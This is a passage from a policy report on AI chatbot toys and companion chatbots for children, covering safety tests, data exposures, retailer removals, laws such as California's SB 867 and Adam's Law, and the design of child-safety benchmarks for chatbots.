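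PIRG's researchers were adults looking for failures, so their results show what a toy can be led to say, but not how often an ordinary child would hear it. Other tests have the same limitation. Common Sense Media tested a plush alien called Grem, a stuffed dinosaur called Bondu and the Miko 3, and judged 27% of the responses unsuitable for children, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). That percentage would change with the questions asked. Tangermann's *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (2026) reports that NBC News got a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, to describe gang rape and executions by asking it about historical atrocities.

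Chatbot toys can fail even when nobody is trying to provoke them. In a BBC test described by TechRadar, a reporter asked a teddy bear how babies are made. The bear apparently misheard and replied, "I can't help with killing you." A laboratory would not have found this fault by typing the same question into the underlying language model, because the fault arose when the toy converted speech to text. Testing the model alone is therefore not enough, just as testing only a crib's bolts would not be.

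### Kumma's withdrawal and return

FoloToy's Kumma bear cost $99 and ran on GPT-4o, according to Moneywise. The day after PIRG published its 2025 report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's policies, according to the news article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy stopped selling the bear and carried out a safety audit. By December 2025 Kumma was on sale again, and PIRG found that it no longer explained matches or sexual kinks. It still performed well in the 2026 tests.

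This is an example of a product improving without a recall order or a new law. The bunny is a less encouraging example. After PIRG found that it gave sexually explicit answers, its maker, Alilo, said in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review", but PIRG got such answers from the bunny again in 2026.

OpenAI could act quickly against FoloToy because it supplied the model, but model suppliers seem to do little checking before a toy maker uses their systems. In March 2026, PIRG reported finding more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's technology. Its researchers also registered with AI companies as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." and built imitation teddy bear chatbots on three major platforms, each in less than 15 minutes. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that most companies asked only for an email address, a credit card and agreement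 to their terms. Google's terms for Gemini prohibited its use in products for under-18s, but PIRG found it in toys.

A toy maker that buys access to a language model also gets nothing comparable to a paint supplier's laboratory result. The model's supplier has usually built it for adults and may change it, and the toy maker adds its own instructions and filters.

### Recordings and transcripts

A toy that converses through the internet also collects what children say, and two companies have had trouble protecting that information. In January 2026 the security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis showed that anyone with a Google account could log in to an online portal run by Bondu, the dinosaur's maker. WIRED reported that the portal exposed more than 50,000 conversation transcripts, along with children's names and birth dates. Bondu took the portal down within minutes of hearing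 from the researchers and restored it with proper access controls the next day.

The following month, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Miko about a publicly accessible database that held thousands of its robots' audio replies to children. Miko denied leaking user data. Even if the database held no recordings of children's voices, a robot's reply can reveal a child's name or what the child has just said.

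Federal privacy law requires companies to protect children's data, but no laboratory has to check a toy's online accounts before the toy goes on sale. Parental settings may not help much either. Ropet claims that a "Minor Mode" stops its robotic pet from taking new photographs, but in PIRG's tests the toy still took them in that mode.

### Retailers act before the law

On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts sent a letter asking Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys marketed to, or likely to be used by, children under 16 until independent tests showed the toys to be safe. They also asked for refunds for families who had already bought one. In the letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), they objected to withdrawing products "one at a time after harm is found".

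Nine days later, the campaign group Fairplay announced that Amazon had removed most AI toys aimed at children. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) lists Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs and Alilo among the brands affected. Amazon said brands selling AI toys must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Walmart and Macy's had made similar moves about two weeks earlier, according to *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

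Amazon's policy resembles pre-market approval, except that a shop makes the decision. Fairplay complained that how the company would assess the toys was unclear and asked for a transparent process. Some AI toys remained on the site, and eBay had not followed Amazon's example. Earlier in November, Amazon had removed the plush rabbit that gave sexualised answers in Britain, but a campaign group said it was back after 48 hours under a different seller. Amazon then removed the second listing.

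### Bans in California, Congress and Britain

California has gone further than the shops with a new law, SB 867, that bans making or selling toys containing a companion chatbot until 1 January 2031. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 1 on 31 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026), and it should take effect at the start of 2027. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, wanted a four-year pause to give regulators time to develop safety rules. The version that the Senate first passed covered toys for anyone under 18, but *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Padilla's office, gives the final age limit as 16.

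The ban covers only chatbots that can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). A company might therefore argue that the ban does not apply to a toy that forgets each conversation, although such a toy can still tell a child where to find knives.

The bill's supporters included its sponsor, the children's charity Children Now. The California Retailers Association opposed an earlier version. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) predicted that that version would lead to more civil lawsuits, in which people could seek damages and court orders. Enforcement may therefore depend more on private lawsuits than on inspectors, and foreign sellers with no American office would be hard to sue.

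Maryland legislators have also considered bills on AI toys, but Padilla's office describes California's moratorium as the first in the country. The proposed federal AI Children's Toy Safety Act, like the AI LEAD Act, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Mortimer reports that the 52 MPs and peers who wrote to the government in November, led by Baroness Finlay, want the Business Secretary to use powers he already holds, so the British proposal needs no new law. The government said it was "urgently investigating" the rabbit, but has not announced a ban on AI toys as a group.

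### The European rules for 2030

The European Union's new Toy Safety Regulation deals directly with some of these dangers. It requires makers to consider risks to children's mental health and cognitive development as well as physical dangers. The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but most of it applies only from 1 August 2030. Until then, makers follow a 2009 directive, which requires in general terms that toys be safe but was written long before generative AI.

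The regulation also helps determine which toys fall under the strictest applicable duties of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Those duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. An AI system in a toy is high-risk if it is a safety component, which includes a part whose failure endangers health, and if toy law also requires an outside body to assess the toy.

European toy makers can usually assess their own products if they follow official standards that cover all the relevant hazards. No such standard covers conversation, so the maker of a chatbot toy may well need an outside assessment. Whether the chatbot is a safety component is less clear. A company could argue that its purpose is to entertain, while a regulator could point out that its failure can endanger health, for example if it sends a toddler to look for bleach.

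Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's age-related vulnerabilities and distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. When the European Commission proposed the act in 2021, it gave voice-assisted toys that encourage dangerous behaviour as an example of what it wanted to ban. But the threshold for the ban is high, and it does not include a test that toy makers can run before sale.

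### Ratings and voluntary tests instead

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued after PIRG's 2025 report that parents and independent experts should set the limits on AI toys. It recommended ratings like those for video games, independent laboratories like Good Housekeeping's, and voluntary standards. It warned that strict federal rules would slow innovation and lock in today's ideas about childhood. Cato also cited research in which preschoolers learned language better from a responsive social robot, and noted that imaginary friends are common and generally linked to better social skills. It added that parents had coped with earlier scares over Tamagotchis and smart speakers.

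Kumma's improvement supports part of this argument. A private group found the fault, a supplier suspended the maker, and the maker fixed the bear, all within weeks. Retailers have also acted faster than Congress. But Alilo had the same warning and a year to respond, and its bunny still gave explicit answers. Publicity seems to work best on companies that care about their reputation, and many online sellers of cheap toys can change their name.

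Ratings would be harder to apply to a chatbot than to a video game. A game's rating describes content its developer wrote in advance, and the American ratings board doesn't rate what players say to one another online. Conversation with an AI toy is unpredictable in the same way as conversation between players. Age labels on the toys are also unreliable. According to Daily Voice, many Amazon listings promoted toys for children as young as three while showing age settings of 16 to 18.

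Cato's account of child development also weakens its case for relying on parents. Cato says children don't reliably separate fantasy from reality until about seven or eight, and treat responsive toys as "real enough" before then. A parent could test a bear for five minutes, hear nothing wrong and leave it with a four-year-old for the afternoon, when its filters might fail.

Opponents have a stronger case against a complete ban. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), testimony from another libertarian group, objected that the bill would deny children potentially beneficial technology. Until 2031, California's moratorium will keep out a carefully designed language tutor as well as the worst chatbot toys, and nobody knows how much children would have gained from the tutor. A mandatory test of toys' conversation would allow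 the better ones to be sold, but F963 has no such test, and the moratorium will expire even if nobody has written one.

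## What the law requires before a chatbot is offered to children

From July 2027, California will require any company that lets children use a companion chatbot to assess the chatbot's dangers to them before releasing it. The requirement comes from SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026. The law applies to chatbots on phones and websites, which the state's moratorium on chatbot toys does not cover.

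Adam's Law builds on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, which requires much less. Under SB 243, a company may not let a companion chatbot talk to anyone unless the company has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users to crisis services. If the company knows that a user is under 18, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The company does not have to show that any of these measures work, and if it never asks users their ages, it will seldom know which of them are minors.

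### Who is covered

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which is based on what the system can do, regardless of what the company calls it (text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Eichen and Leong therefore expect the law to cover some general chatbots too, according to *Adam's Law* (2026), their commentary for the law firm ZwillGen. If a child uses one of these chatbots for both homework and comfort, the law may well protect the child in both conversations.

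The law does not cover customer service bots, simple voice assistants or bots that discuss only a video game. It also does not cover chatbots that a college offers solely for education or an employer offers solely to its staff.

The law defines a child as anyone under 18. A company that keeps children out only has to determine its users' ages and explain publicly how it does so. Some companies may find that cheaper than making their chatbots suitable for children.

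### Checking a user's age

A company must either determine each user's age or treat every user as a child. For apps, it can rely on another California law, which requires a phone or computer's operating system to collect the user's age when somebody sets up an account. The system then sends the app the user's age group (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult). Whoever sets up the account simply states the age, so a child who borrows a parent's tablet will probably be identified as an adult.

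A website may not receive such a signal, in which case the company must meet a standard that California's attorney general is writing for social media. Eichen and Leong report that the draft allows face scans, government identification and cryptographic methods that confirm whether a person is a minor without revealing anything else. It does not allow companies to rely on the age a user states. A teenager could therefore face a stricter check in a browser than in the same company's app.

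The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to age checks for chatbots because adults have to go through them too. People ask chatbots about illness, sex and debt, and some will not ask if they must first show identification. Hackers may also steal the documents or face scans from companies. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the technology think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Ambrose (2026) calls age verification an ineffective idea borrowed from social media laws.

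Crib rules need no age check, because only small children sleep in cribs. A chatbot company can't give children special protection without some idea of which users are children, and an age bracket from the operating system reveals much less than a passport. The privacy objection to age checks is stronger for websites. A company could avoid checks by giving everyone the children's version, but few are likely to do so, because adults would then be limited to two hours a day unless the company actually knew they were not children.

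### The assessment before release

The main new duty applies before a company releases a new or "substantially modified" chatbot that children may use. The company must write a risk assessment covering physical and financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. It must summarise its evaluation results and describe its methods, including any public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing models. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it found and document them.

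A car seat maker also checks its own product, but against a fixed standard. If the dummy's head injury score exceeds 1,000, the seat fails. Adam's Law sets no such score and does not list questions that every company must put to its chatbot. Suppose a company finds that its chatbot mishandles 2% of test conversations about self-harm, adds a filter and gets the figure down to 1%. The law requires only that the measures be reasonable and does not specify whether 1% is low enough. The company does not send the assessment to the state before release, so it may be a year or more before any outsider reads it.

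Companies update chatbots often, so much depends on what counts as "substantially modified". Adam's Law defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have been hard to classify. A prosecutor could argue that a chatbot that suddenly flatters its users has changed materially, especially as the law restricts excessive flattery of children. The company, though, might have regarded the update as minor until users complained. The rule for cribs deals with this problem by covering changes that a careful maker "should know" could matter, but Adam's Law has no such wording.

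### The independent audit

Large companies will also need an outside auditor. A chatbot already on the market must have its first audit by 1 January 2029, and one launched after that date must have an audit before its release. Audits then follow every two years. A company also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The company therefore has a reason to find no increase, because it would then avoid the cost and delay of an audit.

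CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The company being audited still hires the auditor, though, just as crib makers hire the laboratories that test their cribs.

A laboratory tests the crib itself, while the auditor examines the company's policies, internal controls and records of its own testing. The law does not require the auditor to try the chatbot. An audit could confirm that a company followed a thorough procedure and still miss that its chatbot helps a 13-year-old hide an eating disorder. The law also sets no pass mark for the audit. The auditor lists any material departures from the law, and a prosecutor may act on them later.

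The company sends the attorney general a summary of the report within 30 business days and posts a shorter one on its website within 90 days. The attorney general can demand the full report only "for cause" and must then keep it confidential, so parents will have to rely mainly on what the company chooses to put in the public summary.

Until 2032, companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audit, though not from the risk assessment. Character Technologies, now bankrupt, would almost certainly have qualified. The exemption is much broader than the one Congress gave small toy makers in 2011 and, unlike that one, applies regardless of how dangerous the product is.

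The California Assembly's *SB 1119*, a committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill, records business groups' objections that the duties were too prescriptive, overlapped with SB 243 and would cost start-ups disproportionately. The final law removes most of the overlap and exempts start-ups from the audit. That exemption may be too broad if many children use small companies' chatbots, but nobody seems to have measured how many do.

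### Settings, speech and parents

Adam's Law also regulates how the chatbot treats a child once it is in use. By default, the company must:

- turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions on memory for users aged 16 and 17
- end any continuous session after one hour
- limit the child to two hours a day across all its companion chatbots

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

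The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks and suggesting that children hide their use of the chatbot from parents. Some of these are fairly easy to recognise, but others, such as praise "disproportionate to the context", will be much harder for a company or a court to judge.

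Rules on what a chatbot may say raise the free speech question that the judge in *Garcia* left open. Children have First Amendment rights too, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling them violent video games. Courts may also block the risk assessment requirement. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked the part of another California children's law that required companies to assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content. The court thought this requirement probably compelled companies to express opinions, in violation of the First Amendment.

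California can reply that an assessment of a company's own chatbot is closer to a crash test report than to an opinion about other people's writing. A ban on simulated romance with a 12-year-old also still lets the child read love stories, and the law expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But a chatbot's behaviour consists of words, so the distinction may not persuade every judge. The time limits look less open to legal challenge because they apply whatever the conversation is about.

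ITIF also objects that many laws leave too little to families. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and narrow safeguards against documented harms. Adam's Law is partly consistent with her approach, because a parent may relax every default, but the limits stay on if the parent does nothing. Many parents will never open the settings, just as many never fastened the top tether on a car seat.

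If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the law requires it to either alert a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Because a parent can be the source of the danger, the company must use the crisis line if alerting the parent would risk serious harm to the child.

### Penalties and dates

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a court counted 10,000 children as affected by one negligent violation, the company could owe $50 million. Families can sue over actual harm caused by failures in the child safeguards, such as the crisis protocol, the default settings or the restrictions on behaviour. Emotional harm qualifies only if it amounts to serious distress. Families can't sue under this law over a skipped risk assessment or audit.

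A company that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. It does not have to tell a regulator, whereas a crib maker that knew the same about its crib would have to report to CPSC within 24 hours. The attorney general must set up a public complaints system by 1 January 2028, but a complaint will be made only if a parent or somebody else suspects the chatbot.

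The timetable also seems to leave a six-month gap. Adam's Law repeals SB 243's three rules for known minors on 1 January 2027, but their replacements do not start until 1 July. Unless the legislature acts, neither law will require companies in that period to remind children to take breaks or to restrict sexually explicit images for them. SB 243's suicide protocol stays in force throughout.

### Other states

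Most state chatbot laws and bills concern how a chatbot behaves or who may use it. Under many of them, the rules for minors apply only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Colorado's 2026 law is stricter because, Eichen and Leong report, it requires companies to estimate users' ages on any publicly available conversational AI service, whether or not it is a companion chatbot.

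In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would prohibit companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, even with a parent's consent, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). In September, Pennsylvania's House passed a bill with safeguards for children who use AI companions. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026) reports that a senior Republican thought it too invasive. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes how companies have sought exemptions for some of their main products.

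Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. The risk is real because a company might have to exclude a teenager in New York, offer the same teenager a restricted version in California and follow a third set of rules in Pennsylvania. States can reduce such conflicts by copying one another, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age checks to satisfy both California and Colorado.

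Under product safety law, a state generally can't impose its own different standard for a crib or car seat when a federal standard already covers the same risk. This suits manufacturers, but it depends on having a federal standard. If Congress overrode state chatbot laws without setting a federal standard, companies would have uniform rules, but children would lose the protection they now have.

### Federal bills

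Congress has several bills before it but has enacted none of them, and all will lapse in January 2027. The GUARD Act, which has attracted the most attention, would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office.

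The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) before advancing it, and the bill's text shows both versions. The original would have frozen every existing chatbot account until the user proved his or her age, and it defined a companion by what the company designed it to do. The new definition covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship, for instance by persistently expressing affection or presenting itself as a character. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports that civil liberties groups still consider the language too broad. Under either version, a company could release a new companion to adults without assessing it first.

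The CHATBOT Act would give parents more control. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* says that companies would have to offer family accounts, get a parent's consent before a teenager uses a chatbot, and start minors on the most protective settings. The committee approved the bill unanimously on 5 August 2026.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long companies keep memories of children's conversations. Senator Ted Cruz argued that parents should be able to allow longer memory, which could help a child learn a language, while Senator Maria Cantwell thought unlimited memory too risky (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). The committee removed families' right to sue during the same meeting, according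 to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

Of the federal bills, the SAFE KIDS Act comes closest to the rules for cribs. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff presented it on 23 June 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026), but it was not among the bills the Commerce Committee approved in August. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* covers nearly all open-ended chatbots, not just companion chatbots. A company would have to assess the risks before offering children a chatbot or a materially different version of one, and once a year after that.

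The bill would also require an independent audit every year, and it goes further than Adam's Law on this point. The auditor would test the chatbot's outputs from controlled accounts, including by trying to provoke bad answers, and the company would send a report to the FTC. But the first audit could take place after release. Equally protective state laws would stay in force, so the bill would not end the patchwork of state laws that ITIF describes.

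The bill's rules on auditor independence may be too strict to work. An auditor could not have received money from any chatbot provider in the previous three years, yet the provider being audited must pay for the audit. Under a literal reading, a firm that was paid for one audit could not do another for three years. The FTC would probably have to find a way for companies to fund audits without paying the auditors directly.

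Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the CHATBOT Act but wants a broader duty of care towards minors. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill mainly about social media, contains a similar duty. David Inserra of the Cato Institute calls that bill "a dangerous assault on free speech" because officials could treat lawful content as a danger to children. Limiting the duty to design features, such as memory, notifications and age checks, would address much of his objection, but it would miss some of the worst cases, in which the harm comes from what the chatbot says.

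The House passed its own children's online safety package in June, and Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) identified the competing Senate measure as an obstacle. Approval in one chamber is a weak sign that a bill will become law. In the previous Congress, the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by a wide margin, but it stalled in the House.

### The European Union and Britain

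The EU's AI Act requires little of an ordinary chatbot before release. Since August 2026, companies have had to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities applies to chatbots as it does to toys, with the same high threshold. The act lists grading pupils as a high-risk use but not companionship, so an AI tutor that marks a child's essays may face stricter duties than a chatbot that presents itself as the child's romantic partner.

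Developers of the most powerful general models have further duties, including evaluating their models and reducing "systemic" risks. These duties mainly address large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and do not amount to a test of whether a chatbot is suitable for a ten-year-old.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 predates most of the concern about companion chatbots. It covers services on which users share content with one another, search services and pornography. Ofcom, the regulator, says the act applies to sites where users create chatbots for other people and to chatbots that search the web. A chatbot that only talks privately to one user and doesn't search the web can fall outside it. In February 2026, the government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but much of what worries parents, such as emotional dependence, isn't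 illegal.

Where the act applies, a company whose service children are likely to use must assess the risks to them and protect them from content such as encouragement of suicide or eating disorders. The company must repeat the assessment before significantly changing the service's design or operation, but it may launch a new service first and finish the assessment some months later. No outsider checks the assessment in advance, but fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

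### Where each measure falls

Adam's Law and the SAFE KIDS Act require evidence before a chatbot's release, and the British act requires it before a significant change. Only Adam's Law requires an outside check before release. That requirement starts in 2029 and applies to large companies, and the check is an audit of procedures rather than a test of the chatbot. No measure requires permission from a public authority.

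| Measure | Evidence before release | Outsider's check before release | Permission | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car seat (US) | Yes, the maker's own | No | No | Self-certification |
| Crib (US) | Yes | Yes, a laboratory test | No | Third-party testing |
| Prescription medicine (US) | Yes | Yes, by a public authority | Yes | Pre-market approval |
| SB 243 | No, only a suicide protocol | No | No | Self-certification, for the protocol only |
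| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Yes, the company's own | No | No | Self-certification, without a fixed standard |
| Adam's Law, large companies from 2029 | Yes | Yes, an audit of procedures | No | Between self-certification and third-party testing |
| Colorado's age-estimation duty | No | No | No | None; identifies minors |
| New York bill and GUARD Act | No | No | No | None; restrict who may use companions |
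| CHATBOT Act (bill) | No | No | No | None; gives parents control |
| SAFE KIDS Act (bill) | Yes, the company's own | No, but yearly outside tests | No | Self-certification |
| EU AI Act, ordinary chatbot | No, only disclosure | No | No | Self-certification, for disclosure only |
| UK Online Safety Act, where it applies | Yes, before significant changes | No | No | Self-certification, for changes |

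## How a chatbot could be tested before release

Adam's Law sets no test that a chatbot must pass. Car seats have the crash test, which works as law because it has four features:

- a defined hazard, a frontal crash at about 30 mph
- a procedure that different laboratories can repeat
- measurements linked to injury, such as the head injury criterion
- a pass mark for each measurement

A chatbot test could go wrong in the same way as the 1971 car seat test, which used a slow pull, if it measured something easy to count but only loosely related to harm.

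### Chatbots and the four features

Some hazards are fairly easy to define. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* lists five "Red Line" harms that its Youth AI Safety Institute tests for, including facilitating suicide and disordered eating. If a 14-year-old asks a chatbot to help plan a suicide, most experts would agree it should refuse, name a crisis line and urge the child to tell an adult. Emotional dependence is harder to define because the same warm reply might comfort one lonely child and make another less likely to look for friends.

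Chatbot tests are hard to repeat because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. When the Institute criticised Google's AI search in July 2026, Google said it could not recreate the findings, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). The Institute thought that answers should vary less when the stakes are so high. Testers can ask each question many times and report how often the chatbot fails. Some researchers instead turn the randomness off, which makes their results easier to repeat but makes the chatbot they test less like the one children use.

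Measurement is the weakest part of chatbot testing. Engineers based the head injury criterion on experiments about how much force a human head can withstand, but nobody knows how much a missing hotline number adds to a teenager's risk of suicide. Testers instead count the answers that experts or parents find unacceptable, and people disagree about which answers those are. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) had a second parent check another parent's ratings for 30 prompts, and the two agreed 78% of the time. After a correction for chance, agreement was about 0.53, where 1 is perfect.

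To pass, a chatbot must currently detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, a figure the Institute based on clinical guidance and expert advice. A regulator can't enforce that figure precisely using a test with few prompts. A chatbot whose true detection rate is 95% would score below 95% on about four in ten tests of 200 prompts. To be reasonably sure that a chatbot met the standard, a regulator would have to allow no more than four misses in 200, a score of 98%. Makers of painted toys face the same problem when a lead reading is close to the legal limit.

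### Tests of single replies

Most child-safety benchmarks send a model one prompt and grade the reply. The early ones concentrated on refusals. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025), which grew out of a case study of a middle-school chatbot, tests whether models refuse unsafe requests from children. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) has 200 prompts for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, and grades replies on a scale from 0 to 5 to distinguish clear refusals from vague ones. It tested models from eight families, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and found serious weaknesses. However, it adapted its prompts from collections designed to attack chatbots for adults, so the wording may not resemble what children ask.

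A refusal can also be the wrong answer. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask. When nothing in the question suggested that a child was asking, 84% of the replies about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. A test that checked only whether the model refused would have passed these replies. Of another 65 replies, to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing the harm, about a quarter referred the child to a parent or relative without allowing for that possibility.

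Arif and colleagues used an AI judge to score models' replies on a scale of 1 to 5. With no indication of the user's age, the models averaged between 2.7 and 3.3. With one added sentence identifying the user as a child aged 7 to 11, every model scored above 3.8, and the best reached 4.98. The judge's scores may not match a child psychologist's, since nobody had calibrated them directly against expert ratings. But the large improvement suggests that many models can already answer children better than they do by default.

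*We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* (Herlin) reports a similar result from KORA, a free benchmark in which an AI plays the child. Telling the models the user's age raised their scores by an average of 26 points out of 100. Anthropic's models had a median score of 75%, OpenAI's 55% and Mistral's 13%.

Newer models were not reliably safer. OpenAI's score rose nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, then fell with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini 3 models scored below Gemini 2.5 Flash, and xAI's Grok lost about 11 points over three releases, while Anthropic's models improved steadily. These companies have since released newer models, so the rankings are dated, but the uneven results are still a good reason to test each release instead of assuming it is at least as safe as the last.

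A total score can also mislead parents about what a benchmark measured. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found failure rates from 2% to 58% among seven leading models. But only four of their twelve categories concern a child talking to a chatbot, while the other eight concern people who use AI to harm children, for example by asking for help with grooming or extortion. A model could do badly overall and still treat young users well, or the reverse.

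Companies could also train their models on a published benchmark. A car seat built to pass the crash test will still protect a child in a similar crash, but a model may learn the right answers to 500 published prompts and fail when a child words the question differently. A regulator could deal with this by publishing the grading rules and some examples, so that companies know what the test requires, while keeping the actual prompts secret and changing them regularly.

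### Harm that builds over a conversation

Small risks add up over many replies. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1% of messages about self-harm. It would score 99% on a test of single replies. If each reply carried the same independent risk, a teenager who sent 100 such messages would have a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, chance of getting at least one harmful answer. In practice the risk isn't independent, because each reply depends on what came before, and a chatbot that has started to go along with a dangerous idea may well continue.

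A danger can also be obvious from a whole conversation but not from any single message. A teenager who mentions not sleeping may be worried about exams, but one who later mentions hearing voices may need urgent help. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), produced with psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm lab, tested ChatGPT with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI on 13 mental health conditions. The tests used teen accounts for all except Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer to minors. The chatbots often responded well to clear statements in short exchanges. In longer conversations they missed warning signs, were distracted by side issues and became less safe.

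Arif and colleagues tested whether a model's answers to a child get worse over a conversation. They had one AI model play the child and ask five questions in a row. Answers often got worse, though the stronger models were steadier. The largest average drop was almost one point out of five. Scores fell mainly because the tested models refused more often with generic replies and gave less emotional support, not because they produced more harmful content. Telling the tested models the child's age raised their scores but did not significantly slow the decline.

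Simulated children let researchers look for dangerous replies without exposing real children to them, but the simulations are imperfect. People who checked the questions from Arif's simulated child rated 70% clearly childlike and another 26% childlike with minor problems. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) simulated children at different stages of development and found that models were less safe with the younger ones. This could partly reflect how the simulation portrays younger children, so researchers would need to check it against real conversations.

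### ChatGPT for Teens

The most detailed recent test of a finished product is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The Institute had already tested ChatGPT's teen accounts when OpenAI launched new protections for users aged 13 to 17 on 18 August 2026, so it ran the same prompts again. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. These are the results for accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

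| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is a difference of about six replies, which could easily be chance. But both figures are far below 95%, and the figure for suicide and self-harm alone was 88% in both periods. Some changes were much larger; for example, the share of replies on depression that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the teen mode did not necessarily cause the difference. The Institute did not calculate how often its raters agreed.

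ChatGPT did better at refusing, and generally did not provide methods of self-harm or take part in sexual roleplay. It also recommended crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though the experts judged that none of the 30 needed a referral. If a test counted only missing referrals, a company could pass it by adding a hotline number to every reply, and teenagers would probably stop reading it. A sound test would therefore also need to count unnecessary referrals.

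OpenAI disputes the Institute's results on alerts to parents. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents and played teenagers in crisis for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said many of these tests took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The Institute replied that some accounts had been linked for longer than the three hours OpenAI had specified. Its testers did receive four alerts on accounts they had used for weeks of crisis prompts, so an account's age or history may affect whether an alert is sent.

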